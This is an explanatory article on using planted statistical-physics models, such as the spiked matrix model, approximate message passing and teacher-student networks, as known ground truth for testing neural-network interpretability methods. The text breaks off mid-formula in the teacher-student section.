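# Planted statistical-physics models as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

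## Why interpretability needs known answers, and what a planted model provides

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network consists of layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, are learned from examples. Because nobody writes down the steps the network will perform, researchers study it by measuring and altering its activations (the numbers its units take on while it processes an input). The resulting explanations are hard to check because, for most networks, nobody knows the right one in advance.

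Planted models are one proposed remedy. A planted model is a probability model in which someone draws a hidden signal and then generates data from it, so they know the signal that anyone given only the data would have to infer. Statistical physicists have studied such models for decades, and for many of them they can calculate the best possible inference and the point at which recovery becomes impossible. The proposal is to train networks on planted data, apply interpretability methods to those networks, and compare the results with what is already known from the theory and from how the data was generated. An obvious weakness is that knowing the planted signal doesn't establish how a particular network uses the data, which the designer of the data does not control.

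### What an interpretability claim asserts

An interpretability claim is a claim that a particular trained network represents some quantity at some place inside it, or that it reaches its output by certain steps. These steps and intermediate quantities are the network's mechanism. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such claims to be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe causes, and be open to refutation.

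The simplest evidence comes from a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records one layer's activations, and fits the probe to the known values of the variable on some of the inputs. If the probe then predicts the variable on the rest, the layer carries that information. For instance, in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) used linear probes to read the hidden variables of a synthetic dataset from network activations. Such a result doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

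A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the original network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't choose a variable beforehand, but label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction for "scientist" that splits into separate directions for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. Both dictionaries may reconstruct the activations well, so good reconstruction doesn't show which of them, if either, matches the units the original network computes with.

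In a causal intervention, the researcher changes something inside the network, usually an activation, and observes the effect on the output. PIRAMID, a research division of Principles of Intelligence, reports a variant that changes weights in small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). Earlier work had shown that such networks rely on sine and cosine waves of the inputs. Deleting the weight directions associated with those waves reduced accuracy far more than deleting an equal number of random ones. This is better evidence than a probe gives because the intervention tests what the network depends on, but it doesn't establish what the network does with those directions.

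All three kinds of evidence can mislead without any outward sign. For example, an untrained network, which has learned nothing, can yield explanations that look compelling, according to the announcement of *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. Researchers do not even agree on what the parts of an explanation should be. SAEs owe much of their appeal to the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now argues that they mostly do not. Cammarata's audit of the language model Qwen3-32B classified about 90 percent of neurons as having one main job and only 2 to 4 percent as arbitrary mixtures, and SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,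 2026) cites a companion Goodfire post in which pruning the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. But nobody knows how these networks are really organised, so a defender of SAEs can accept every measurement and still reject Cammarata's conclusion.

One response to this problem is to stop trying to recover the whole mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress empirically. That is a reasonable choice for a team that wants, for example, a working detector of some bad behaviour. But anyone who claims that a method recovers mechanisms still needs at least one case with a known mechanism to test it on.

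### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested their field's methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate each one while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Jonas and Kording ran the standard analyses on the simulated activity as if it came from a brain.

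Several of those analyses resemble interpretability methods. A tuning curve relates one unit's activity to an outside variable, much as a probe does for a layer. A few transistors showed strong tuning to the brightness of the pixel last drawn on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they plotted was directly connected with brightness. They also used matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, describes the activity of many units in terms of a few components, in this case six. They compared these components with 25 known signals in the chip and found good matches to its clock and to its switch between reading and writing memory. The matches were correct but explained almost nothing about how the chip processes information.

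Lesions correspond to causal interventions. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Of the few hundred others, some stopped only one game when removed. A careless analyst could have concluded that such a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, when in fact these transistors implement small general-purpose functions, such as adding binary digits.

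How much this counts against the methods is debatable. The recordings covered only the start-up of the games, and Jonas and Kording themselves suspect that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They compared their findings with the textbook account of a processor, without computing an overall score, and judged that the findings fell well short. They could make that judgement because a textbook account existed, which is why they recommended processors as a platform for testing methods of analysis.

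### Furman's dilemma

This kind of test is awkward to apply to trained networks, because they come without the textbook account that a processor has by virtue of being designed. In a 2025 online discussion of methodological standards in interpretability, a developer of InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits, cited the microprocessor study and asked why the field did not require its methods to pass similar tests. The researcher Zach Furman thought this was a good direction but described an obstacle. If experimenters train a model in a realistic way, they do not know whether it learned the algorithm they had in mind. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they have to ask how realistic the forcing and the algorithm are.

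The first half of the dilemma applies even to tiny networks. Knowing a network's task completely does not guarantee knowing its mechanism. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple, completely specified algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the Center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and did not fully understand it.

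Furman did not consider the dilemma unsolvable, but concluded that a score on an interpretability benchmark cannot be relied on as much as a language model's exam score, where a right answer is simply right. Researchers trying to raise their benchmark scores therefore still need ordinary scientific caution. The first half of the dilemma still applies to a network trained in the ordinary way on planted data, but planting gives the experimenter more knowledge of everything except the mechanism.

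### A hidden sign observed through noise

A very small planted model introduces the vocabulary. Someone tosses a fair coin and records s = +1 for heads or s = −1 for tails. Each of three instruments then outputs s plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The readings are 1.5, −0.4 and 0.9, and the task is to infer s from them.

Before the readings each sign had probability one half; this is the prior. The probability of the readings y given a sign is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability distribution of the hidden signal given the data:

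P(s | y) = P(y | s) P(s) / P(y)

For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior odds of +1 against −1 are exp(2S/σ²), where S is the sum of the readings. Here S = 2.0 and σ² = 4, so the odds are e (about 2.72) to 1, and the posterior probability of +1 is 0.73.

The best single answer depends on how errors are measured. Under squared error, it is the posterior mean, tanh(S/σ²), which here is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If all that matters is whether the answer is right, it is the more probable sign, +1. Each is Bayes-optimal for its measure of error, meaning that it achieves the lowest average error possible for someone who knows the generating model but not the signal. An optimal answer can still be wrong: with three readings at this noise level, the more probable sign is correct about 81 percent of the time, which is the highest rate any rule can achieve.

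With 1,000 hidden signs, each with its own three readings, the overlap measures how well a list of guesses matches the planted list. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015), a review of the field, defines it as the fraction of positions on which the two lists agree, so random guessing scores about one half. For two equally likely signs, the more convenient version is twice that fraction minus one, which is zero for random guessing and one for perfect recovery. The optimal rule scores about 0.61 on this scale.

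Zdeborová and Krzakala describe the general recipe as a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher draws hidden values from a prior, generates data from them according to a likelihood, and hands over the data; the student tries to recover the hidden values. If the student also receives the exact prior and likelihood, the problem is Bayes-optimal, and if not, it is mismatched. In the Bayes-optimal case the true signal is, on average, statistically interchangeable with a random draw from the posterior. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition. It allows them to compute the expected error of the best estimator from the posterior alone, without looking at the truth. (For the three readings above, the expected squared error is 1 − 0.46², or about 0.79.)

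The review uses "teacher-student" for every model built in this way. Work on neural networks mostly uses the term more narrowly, for setups where the hidden signal is a teacher network's weights, the teacher labels inputs, and a student network trains on those labels. The original example was the perceptron, a single unit that outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The narrower sense is the useful one for interpretability because the planted object is itself a small network.

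### Four kinds of known answer

For example, a network might be trained with squared error on many triples of readings, each paired with its hidden sign. Given 1.5, −0.4 and 0.9, it outputs 0.46. An observer might know four different things about this example, and a planted model provides some of them much more fully than others.

The experimenter drew the hidden variables s and can look them up. This is almost never possible with natural data. For example, nobody has a list of the true variables behind a page of English.

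The generating model determines the optimal output, but the experimenter still has to calculate it. This takes a line of algebra for one sign, but for a hundred signs that influence one another, calculating the posterior directly means summing over 2^100 combinations, roughly 10^30. The experimenter then depends on helpful structure in the problem, such as a tree-shaped pattern of dependence, for which the belief propagation algorithm is exact. When the optimum can be calculated, it provides a demanding standard for the network's behaviour. The network is trained only on examples and never receives the prior or the likelihood, so if its outputs match the optimum across many inputs, it has learned something equivalent to both.

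Theory can often determine the limits of recovery too. With a single sign, accuracy rises gradually, from 81 percent with three readings to about 98 percent with sixteen. Sharp limits appear in large problems whose hidden variables share their data. Zdeborová and Krzakala discuss planted colouring, in which the teacher colours the nodes of a graph at random, adds edges only between nodes of different colours, and shows the student the edges without the colours. In many large problems of this type, no algorithm can succeed with too few observations per hidden variable, and efficient algorithms exist when there are enough. Some problems also have an intermediate region where the data contain enough information but recovery is computationally much harder. Nobody knows exactly where these boundaries lie for a general inference problem, but where they are known, interpretability researchers gain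 a negative control. If the data contain too little information to recover any of the signal, a network trained only on those data cannot contain it, and a method that reports finding it there has produced a false positive.

The fourth is the mechanism, which planting does not supply. Two networks could both output 0.46 but compute it differently. One adds the three readings in a single step to get S, then computes tanh(S/4). The other takes the readings in turn and updates its probability that s is +1, which is 0.68 after the first reading, 0.63 after the second and 0.73 after the third. It then converts the last probability into 0.46. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

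Probes and interventions can both appear to confirm a false account here, too. The log odds after two readings are half the sum of those readings, so a linear probe on the first network's input layer will recover this "belief after two readings" perfectly, although the network never forms it. If a researcher then shifts the inputs along the probe's direction, the output moves exactly as the running-belief account predicts, because the output depends only on the readings' total. Telling the networks apart requires evidence of where, and at what stage, the intermediate value arises.

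Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, draws the same distinction for agents that act in partly hidden environments. Classical results show that an agent can behave optimally by maintaining a belief state, a posterior over the hidden state of its surroundings. They leave open whether a different design could do as well without one. Proofs of necessity exist under stronger conditions. Nayebi cites work by Richens and colleagues showing that if an agent in a fully observed environment performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of tasks, it must contain a good estimate of how its environment changes in response to its actions. So we can sometimes infer mechanism from optimal output, but this requires a theorem about the particular setting.

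### The PIRAMID programme

PIRAMID, which Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) announced in 2026, is the most organised attempt to turn planted data into tests for interpretability. Its three teams work on learning theory (led by Dmitry Vaintrob), interpretability tools (led by Andrew Mack), and data models and validation (led by Ari Brill). The UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving fund it. The announcement names Simplex, Timaeus and the Alignment Research Center as groups with compatible, theory-minded agendas.

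The parent organisation has meanwhile been recruiting physicists. It held a first workshop in October 2025 and a second, *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 13–17 April 2026. The speakers included Haim Sompolinsky and Cengiz Pehlevan, who work on the theory of neural networks, and the interpretability researcher Yonatan Belinkov.

The programme's stated aim is faithfulness. Principles of Intelligence defines an explanation as faithful if it tracks the mechanism the model learned and uses, not just if it correlates with the model's behaviour. Brill's team is to supply synthetic datasets with known hidden structure and, within a year of the announcement, a public benchmark with stronger guarantees of faithfulness than current evaluations offer. According to a July 2026 progress report, PIRAMID had released its code for generating data and training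 networks on it, but the datasets and the benchmark were still planned. Neither seems to have appeared as of early December 2026.

Under the definition above, the benchmark will have to score claims about mechanism. The team's published experiments so far use probes, which test whether the planted variables can be read from a network. PIRAMID lists causal interventions and a comparison with SAE features as next steps, and the guarantee of faithfulness will depend heavily on the results of those interventions.

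## What theory fixes in advance: optimal error, thresholds and algorithms

A planted model's usefulness for testing depends on how much of the answer theorists can calculate beforehand. The standard example with a sharp threshold is the spiked matrix, for which mathematicians have now proved most of what physicists predicted.

### A matrix that hides a list of signs

Someone tosses a fair coin N times and records the results as a list x of +1s and −1s. They multiply every pair of entries to make a table, x xᵀ, which has +1 wherever two signs agree and −1 wherever they differ. Then they shrink the table and add noise:

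Y = sqrt(λ/N) x xᵀ + W

Here W is a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The task is to infer x from Y. With N = 10,000 and λ = 2, the signal in each entry is ±0.014 against noise of about 1, so a single entry contains almost no information about x. But each sign affects the 9,999 off-diagonal entries in its row. Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2017), in *Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation*, explain that the factor 1/√N makes inferring N unknowns from roughly N² measurements neither trivially easy nor trivially impossible. They also find that, for large N, many kinds of non-Gaussian noise give the same results after an adjustment to λ.

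Every list of signs has the same prior probability, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior

P(x | Y) ∝ exp( sqrt(λ/N) Σ Y_ij x_i x_j ),

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. A list is probable if its signs tend to agree where Y is positive and differ where Y is negative. Physicists know this formula as a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms have random pairwise couplings, and that is why their methods apply. Calculating it directly means summing over 2^N lists.

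Flipping every sign in x leaves Y unchanged, so a method can recover x only up to a global sign flip. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and x is a convenient measure of success because it ignores both this flip and the length of the estimate. It is 0 when the estimate is orthogonal to x and 1 when recovery is perfect.

*Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation* (Miolane, 2018) gives a very short proof of the Nishimori property, which is that a posterior sample is statistically interchangeable with the truth. Drawing x and then Y gives the same joint distribution as drawing Y from its overall distribution and then x from the posterior, so the true x is itself a posterior sample. Two independent posterior samples therefore overlap with each other exactly as much, on average, as either overlaps with the truth. The argument fails if the inference uses the wrong λ or the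 wrong prior.

### PCA and message passing

The obvious first method is principal component analysis (PCA), which here takes the eigenvector of Y with the largest eigenvalue. It ignores the fact that the hidden entries are ±1. Miolane reports that for large N, the largest eigenvalue of Y/√N stays at 2 when λ ≤ 1, and its eigenvector has no correlation with x. Above λ = 1, the eigenvalue rises to √λ + 1/√λ, and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and x is 1 − 1/λ, which is 0.5 at λ = 2.

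A better method starts from belief propagation (BP), a general algorithm for calculating the marginal probability of each hidden variable. The variables form a graph, with an edge between any two that interact directly. BP passes a message in each direction along every edge. The message is the probability that the sending variable is +1, calculated from all its neighbours except the receiver. Leaving out the receiver stops its own evidence from coming straight back and being counted twice. BP gives exact marginals on a tree, which is why tree-structured data will matter later. On a graph with loops, evidence can still return by a longer route, so BP is only approximate.

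In the spiked matrix every variable interacts with every other, so BP needs N(N − 1) messages. Each interaction is very weak, however, and a message from variable j hardly depends on which variable receives it. Approximate message passing (AMP) therefore keeps a single number per variable, m_i, and corrects for the small difference:

m_i(t+1) = tanh( sqrt(λ/N) Σ_j Y_ij m_j(t) − λ(1 − Q(t)) m_i(t−1) )

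where Q(t) is the average of m_j(t)² over all variables. The sum collects the evidence about sign i from all the others. The function tanh turns total evidence into a posterior mean, just as it does for a single sign.

The subtracted term, which physicists call the Onsager term, corrects for the influence of variable i's own earlier estimate. The number m_j(t) already contains a small contribution from m_i(t−1), of size sqrt(λ/N) Y_ij (1 − m_j(t)²) m_i(t−1). The sum multiplies this contribution by sqrt(λ/N) Y_ij again. Since Y_ij² is about 1 on average, the N contributions add up to λ(1 − Q(t)) m_i(t−1), which is what AMP subtracts.

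Without the term, the iteration becomes the one for naive mean field, a standard approximation that treats the variables as independent. Ghorbani, Javadi and Montanari (2018) analysed this approximation in the same model in *An Instability in Variational Inference for Topic Models*. For λ between 1/4 and 1, it returns estimates well away from zero, and its probabilities imply that clearly more than half of the signs are right, but only half are, which is no better than guessing.

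### State evolution and the threshold at λ = 1

AMP has an unusual advantage for anyone who wants to know the answer in advance, because its accuracy at every step follows a recursion in one variable. For large N, the quantity inside the tanh behaves like λq times the true sign plus independent Gaussian noise of variance λq, where q is the average of m_i x_i. So the matrix problem splits into N copies of the problem of one sign observed through noise. Averaging over that noise gives state evolution:

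q ← E[ tanh( λq + sqrt(λq) Z ) ]

with Z a standard Gaussian variable. The Nishimori property makes q also equal to the average of m_i², so the squared cosine between m and x is q²/q, or simply q.

When q is very small, the right-hand side is close to λq − λ²q². If λ is below 1, each step shrinks q toward zero, and AMP recovers none of the signal. If λ is above 1, q grows until it settles at a positive value. AMP therefore begins to recover the signal at λ = 1, the same threshold as PCA.

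At λ = 2, AMP improves on PCA. AMP needs some correlation to start from, because m = 0 is a solution of its equation. Miolane starts it from the top eigenvector. From PCA's 0.50, numerical integration of the recursion gives 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60 over the next three steps, before settling at 0.62.

State evolution describes only AMP, but a separate theorem gives the lowest error that any estimator can achieve, however slow. It expresses this error through the maximum over q of an explicit function. For hidden signs, the maximum lies at the value of q to which AMP converges, so AMP achieves the Bayes-optimal accuracy and no method can exceed 0.62.

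The table compares four outputs at λ = 2. The values come from the large-N formulas, using the better of the two global flips for each output.

| Output at λ = 2 | Squared cosine with x | Signs correct |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from the exact posterior | 0.38 | 81% |
| PCA | 0.50 | 84% |
| PCA, rescaled and passed through tanh | 0.55 | 84% |
| AMP | 0.62 | 87% |

The top row may be surprising. A posterior sample comes from the correct distribution, yet it scores worst here. Rajaraman and Wu (2025), in *Markov Chains Approximate Message Passing*, point out that the posterior mean maximises the expected squared cosine, and that individual samples need not do well on it. (Since the flip makes the plain posterior mean zero, one has to settle on one of the two orientations before averaging.)

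If a trained network begins to recover x at λ = 1, it could be using PCA, AMP or one of several other methods, so a matching threshold doesn't identify the algorithm. Accuracy just above the threshold doesn't distinguish PCA from AMP either, because both have squared cosines close to λ − 1 there. The difference is clearer at higher λ. The squared cosine is 0.33 for PCA and 0.39 for AMP at λ = 1.5, and 0.75 for PCA and 0.92 for AMP at λ = 4.

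The outputs on individual matrices are even more informative. At λ = 2 and N = 10,000, PCA and AMP must disagree on at least about 250 signs for the same matrix, so an experimenter can run both and see which one's signs the network matches. Comparing signs also avoids misjudging a network that computes PCA and then squashes the result, because its squared cosine is better than PCA's but its signs are exactly the same.

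Whether such a comparison works depends on the prior. Miolane shows that if the hidden entries are Gaussian, PCA is itself optimal, so an optimal score would not distinguish it from the other method. A planted test should therefore use a signal on which the candidate algorithms give different results.

### Where recovery is possible but hard

With balanced signs, the information-theoretic and algorithmic thresholds are both at λ = 1, but they can differ when the signal is sparse. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (El Alaoui, Krzakala and Jordan, 2018) considers a signal in which most entries are 0 and the rest are positive or negative with equal probability. If fewer than about 9 percent of the entries are non-zero, recovery becomes possible at some λ below 1, but PCA fails until λ reaches 1.

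Miolane works out a related case, where 5 percent of the entries take one large positive value and the rest take a small negative one. When λ is below about 0.6, nobody can do better than guessing. When λ is above 1, both PCA and AMP recover part of the signal, and AMP is optimal. The range between these values is the hard phase, where the exact posterior mean is correlated with the signal but takes exponential time to calculate by brute force, and neither PCA nor AMP returns anything useful.

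The function that gives the optimal error also shows why AMP gets stuck. AMP starts near q = 0 and moves downhill on the negative of this function. For balanced signs with λ > 1, q = 0 is a local maximum, so AMP moves away from it. In the hard phase, q = 0 lies in a shallow valley, and a ridge separates it from the deeper valley of the optimal solution. Zdeborová and Krzakala connect this with first-order phase transitions. Freezing is one such transition, and very pure water can stay liquid below 0°C because it has no easy route to the more stable state.

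The gap can be very large. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) gives the example of a planted clique, a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph where every other pair is connected with probability one half. In a graph of a million nodes, an exhaustive search could find a clique of a little over 40 nodes. Known fast algorithms need a clique on the order of 1,000 nodes, the square root of a million. AMP works down to about 600, and slower polynomial-time methods can work down to any fixed fraction of 1,000.

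The point where AMP starts to work is not always the algorithmic threshold, although the two coincide for many matrix problems. The spiked tensor model, one of the main examples in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová, 2022), is an exception. In this model, each measurement can involve the product of three or more hidden entries instead of two. It has a hard phase too, but Wein reports that AMP also fails in a region where certain spectral methods (relatives of PCA) succeed.

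### Which of these results are theorems

For balanced signs, mathematicians have proved every result that the comparison at λ = 2 relies on: the behaviour of the top eigenvector, state evolution, the formula for the optimal error, and the impossibility of recovery at λ ≤ 1. For sufficiently sparse or skewed signals, they have proved that the information-theoretic threshold lies below 1 and that PCA fails between that threshold and 1, but not that every fast algorithm fails there. *Optimality of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Spiked Matrix Models* (2024) calls AMP's optimality among polynomial-time algorithms a popular conjecture.

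Some of the evidence for hardness comes from reductions, which convert one problem into another so that a fast algorithm for the second would also solve the first. Brennan and Bresler used one to show that tensor recovery is hard if a version of planted clique is hard, and *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) extends their result to non-Gaussian noise. Such a result is only as strong as its assumption. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) contrasts sparse PCA, where the argument for hardness assumes that planted clique is hard, with sparse linear regression, where it needs only a standard assumption from worst-case complexity theory.

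Other evidence rules out a whole family of algorithms at once. The most popular family is low-degree polynomials of the data (the number of triangles in a graph, for instance, is a polynomial of degree 3). Wein lists dozens of problems in which these polynomials fail just where the known fast algorithms do. In the spiked matrix model, no polynomial of constant degree has a lower error than AMP. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins stated a precise version of this pattern as a conjecture, which says that for a certain class of problems, if low-degree polynomials fail, every fast algorithm fails.

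The conjecture stood for about seven years, until Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari refuted it in 2025. Their counterexample uses an error-correcting code, which a sceptic might regard as contrived. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a more natural one. The task is to tell whether a set of points comes from a smooth, symmetric distribution or from one that places a small fraction of its points exactly at the origin. Polynomial tests fail even at very high degrees, but checking whether any points lie at the origin solves the problem quickly. A slightly looser check still works when noise moves the points. Inference on trees is another exception, since BP is fast and optimal there even where low-degree polynomials fail.

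In test design, an information-theoretic threshold is a firm limit, but an algorithmic threshold is provisional, because a network that succeeds inside a supposed hard phase might have learned a better algorithm than any published so far.

### Controls, ceilings and rival algorithms

For hidden signs, any λ below 1 serves as a negative control, and a probe or SAE that appears to recover x there has produced a false positive. Even a respectable method such as naive mean field can return confident estimates unrelated to the true x.

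The control works only if the experimenter draws a new x for every matrix. If all the training matrices share the same x, a network can store it in its weights, and ten matrices at λ = 0.2 contain as much information about x as one at λ = 2. Wein makes the same point about planted cliques. If the clique's location is fixed, a trivial algorithm can have it hard-coded.

The theoretical limit also depends on whether a tool tries to recover x or only to detect a signal. Below the threshold no method can recover x, but El Alaoui and colleagues show that a test can still tell better than chance whether Y contains a signal. By their formula, when signal and pure noise are equally likely, the best possible test is right about 56 percent of the time at λ = 0.5 and about 66 percent at λ = 0.9. A probe that detects a signal with 60 percent accuracy at λ = 0.9 may therefore be sound.

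Above the threshold, the optimal error sets a ceiling on how well any probe can do. At λ = 2 and for large N, no readout of the activations can, on average, exceed a squared cosine of 0.62 or get more than 87 percent of the signs right. A better score is a reason to look for a leak between training and test data. The ceiling also makes low scores easier to interpret. A probe that gets 86 percent of the signs right is recovering nearly everything that Y contains, even though the score might look mediocre against the planted list.

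Experimenters can avoid the ceiling by testing whether a probe recovers the posterior mean instead of x. The posterior mean is a function of Y, so they can calculate it with AMP, and a perfect score is possible. It is also the more natural thing to look for in a network trained to minimise error. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the network arrived at the posterior mean.

A list of rival algorithms helps here. For the spiked matrix, the list includes PCA, AMP, BP, naive mean field and Glauber dynamics. Glauber dynamics is a sampling method that repeatedly picks one sign at random and redraws it from its distribution given Y and the other signs. Rajaraman and Wu analysed a version that gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, and proved that its correlation with x settles at a fixed point of a recursion much like AMP's. Without unproved assumptions, their theorem guarantees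 some recovery only for λ above about 11.5, although sampling has long worked well in practice.

Outputs can rule out some of these algorithms but do not always identify a single one. AMP, BP and a long average over Glauber samples (with the orientation held fixed) should all end up close to the posterior mean, but their intermediate steps differ. For example, AMP carries forward its estimate from the step before last, and state evolution predicts the accuracy of each successive estimate. An experimenter can look inside a network for both the carried-forward estimate and the predicted accuracies. Similarly, the specialisation transition in the teacher-student setup concerns the student's weights and not just its outputs.

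### Finite matrices, known priors and structured signals

The figures above hold in the limit of large N, but networks train on finite matrices. At N = 100, two unrelated lists of signs typically have an overlap of about 0.1, positive or negative. Because the global flip lets the experimenter choose the better sign, even a useless estimate will appear to recover something. The transition at the threshold is also gradual at finite N, so a negative control should use a λ well below 1.

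Theorists have begun to close this gap. *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models* (2022) analyses AMP without taking N to infinity, and *The spiked matrix model with generative priors* (2019) compares runs on finite matrices with state evolution to show how large the discrepancies are. An experimenter can also simulate AMP at the same N as the network's data. For N up to about 20, a computer can instead calculate the exact posterior by summing over all possible lists, of which there are at most about a million.

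The theory also assumes that λ and the prior are known. A network has to learn both from examples and may get them slightly wrong. The limit on performance still holds, because no method with the wrong λ or prior can beat the optimal one. But the candidate algorithms must now include AMP with the wrong λ, or with a function other than tanh.

Even with a known prior, the standard picture depends on the hidden signs being independent. According to Lesieur and colleagues, the most striking consequence of the Nishimori property is that replica symmetry breaking cannot occur at equilibrium. In replica symmetry breaking, the posterior splits into separate clusters of lists of signs, so the overlap between two samples depends on whether they come from the same cluster.

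Dell'Abate and Budzynski (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Structured Signal*, found that correlated signals can bring it back. They placed hidden signs on a random graph in which every node has three neighbours. Each edge carries a report of whether its two signs agree, and the report is correct with a fixed probability. Neighbouring signs have a known tendency to match or differ. When the signs are independent, recovery requires reports that are correct more than about 85 percent of the time.

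A moderate tendency to match makes the problem slightly easier, lowering that figure to about 84 percent in one example. A stronger tendency makes partial recovery possible without any reports, and in another example the reports add nothing until they are right more than about 77 percent of the time. This affects the choice of baseline, because a network could score well above zero in that case by learning the prior and ignoring its input.

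A strong tendency for neighbours to take opposite signs causes more trouble. In a loop with an odd number of nodes, the signs cannot all differ from their neighbours, and the prior itself splits into clusters. When the reports are weak, the posterior splits too, even though the inference uses the correct model. The Nishimori property still holds, but the posterior lacks the simple structure that theorists usually derive from it. On graphs of 10,000 nodes, BP converged less often as the reports got weaker, and when it did converge, it could do worse than the prior alone.

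Dell'Abate and Budzynski's calculation locates the boundary of this last region but doesn't give the optimal accuracy inside it, and they cannot be sure that their method of drawing hidden signals is reliable there. A benchmark built in that region would have a planted truth but no known upper limit on accuracy. The spiked matrix model is a safer choice for correlated signals. *The spiked matrix model with generative priors* uses signals produced by a random neural network, and there the simple formula still holds and AMP reaches the optimum in the cases analysed.

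## When a student network must contain its teacher's features

In a teacher-student setup, the planted signal is the weights of a teacher network, and the student trains on the teacher's labels. To predict well enough, the student may need its own copies of the teacher's neurons. If it does, anyone who knows the teacher's weights also knows something about the inside of the trained student. This is not true of the spiked matrix model, where the planted signal is a list of signs and two networks could infer the same list by different methods.

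### The overlap matrix

The simplest teacher of this kind has one layer of k hidden neurons. For an input x of d numbers, its output is

y = (1/√k) Σ_i v_i σ(w_i · x / √d)

plus, usually, a little noise. Here w_i is the list of weights from the input to hidden neuron i. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and the readout weight v_i sets how strongly neuron i affects the output. The experimenter draws all the weights at random, labels n random inputs and trains a student on them. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, the setup is matched.

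Even a student that matches the teacher's outputs exactly may have different weights. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their readout weights, doesn't change any output. If σ is tanh, neither does flipping the signs of both w_i and v_i. The student can therefore recover the teacher's neurons only up to symmetries like these.

To compare the two networks, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, use a k-by-k overlap matrix:

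Ω_ij = (teacher's w_i · student's w_j) / d

The weights have mean 0 and variance 1, so for large d the overlap is about 1 between identical neurons. Between unrelated ones it is a random number of order 1/√d, or about 0.08 when d = 150. These invented values show three neurons from each network before and after specialisation:

| | Before: overlap with student neurons 1, 2, 3 | After: overlap with student neurons 1, 2, 3 |
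|---|---|---|
| Teacher neuron 1 | 0.05, −0.09, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.91, −0.04 |
| Teacher neuron 2 | −0.12, 0.03, 0.06 | −0.10, 0.05, 0.88 |
| Teacher neuron 3 | 0.08, 0.07, −0.02 | 0.93, −0.06, 0.09 |

Before specialisation, every entry is about as small as expected by chance. Afterwards, each row and each column has one large entry. Student neuron 2 is nearly a copy of teacher neuron 1, and renumbering the student's neurons would put all the large entries on the diagonal.

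### How far a student can get without specialising

A Hermite expansion splits the teacher's function into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. With d = 150, the linear part has 150 coefficients, the quadratic part 11,325 and the cubic part 573,800. If the number of examples is comparable to d² (22,500), a student can learn the linear part almost perfectly and much of the quadratic part, but it has far too few examples to learn the cubic part one coefficient at a time.

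A teacher with k = 75 has only 11,250 hidden weights, and they determine every coefficient of every part. A student that learns those weights gets the cubic and all higher-degree parts at once. Until then, these parts act like extra noise in the labels.

The higher-order parts may not matter much for prediction. For a ReLU teacher with k = d/2 and equal readout weights, the linear and quadratic parts account for about 97 percent of the output variance. So a student can predict most of the teacher's output without having any neuron that resembles one of the teacher's.

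The remaining 3 percent is where the neurons become necessary. For Gaussian inputs, the covariance between the outputs of the two networks is

Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ² / ℓ!) · (1/k) Σ_ij v_i v′_j Ω_ij^ℓ

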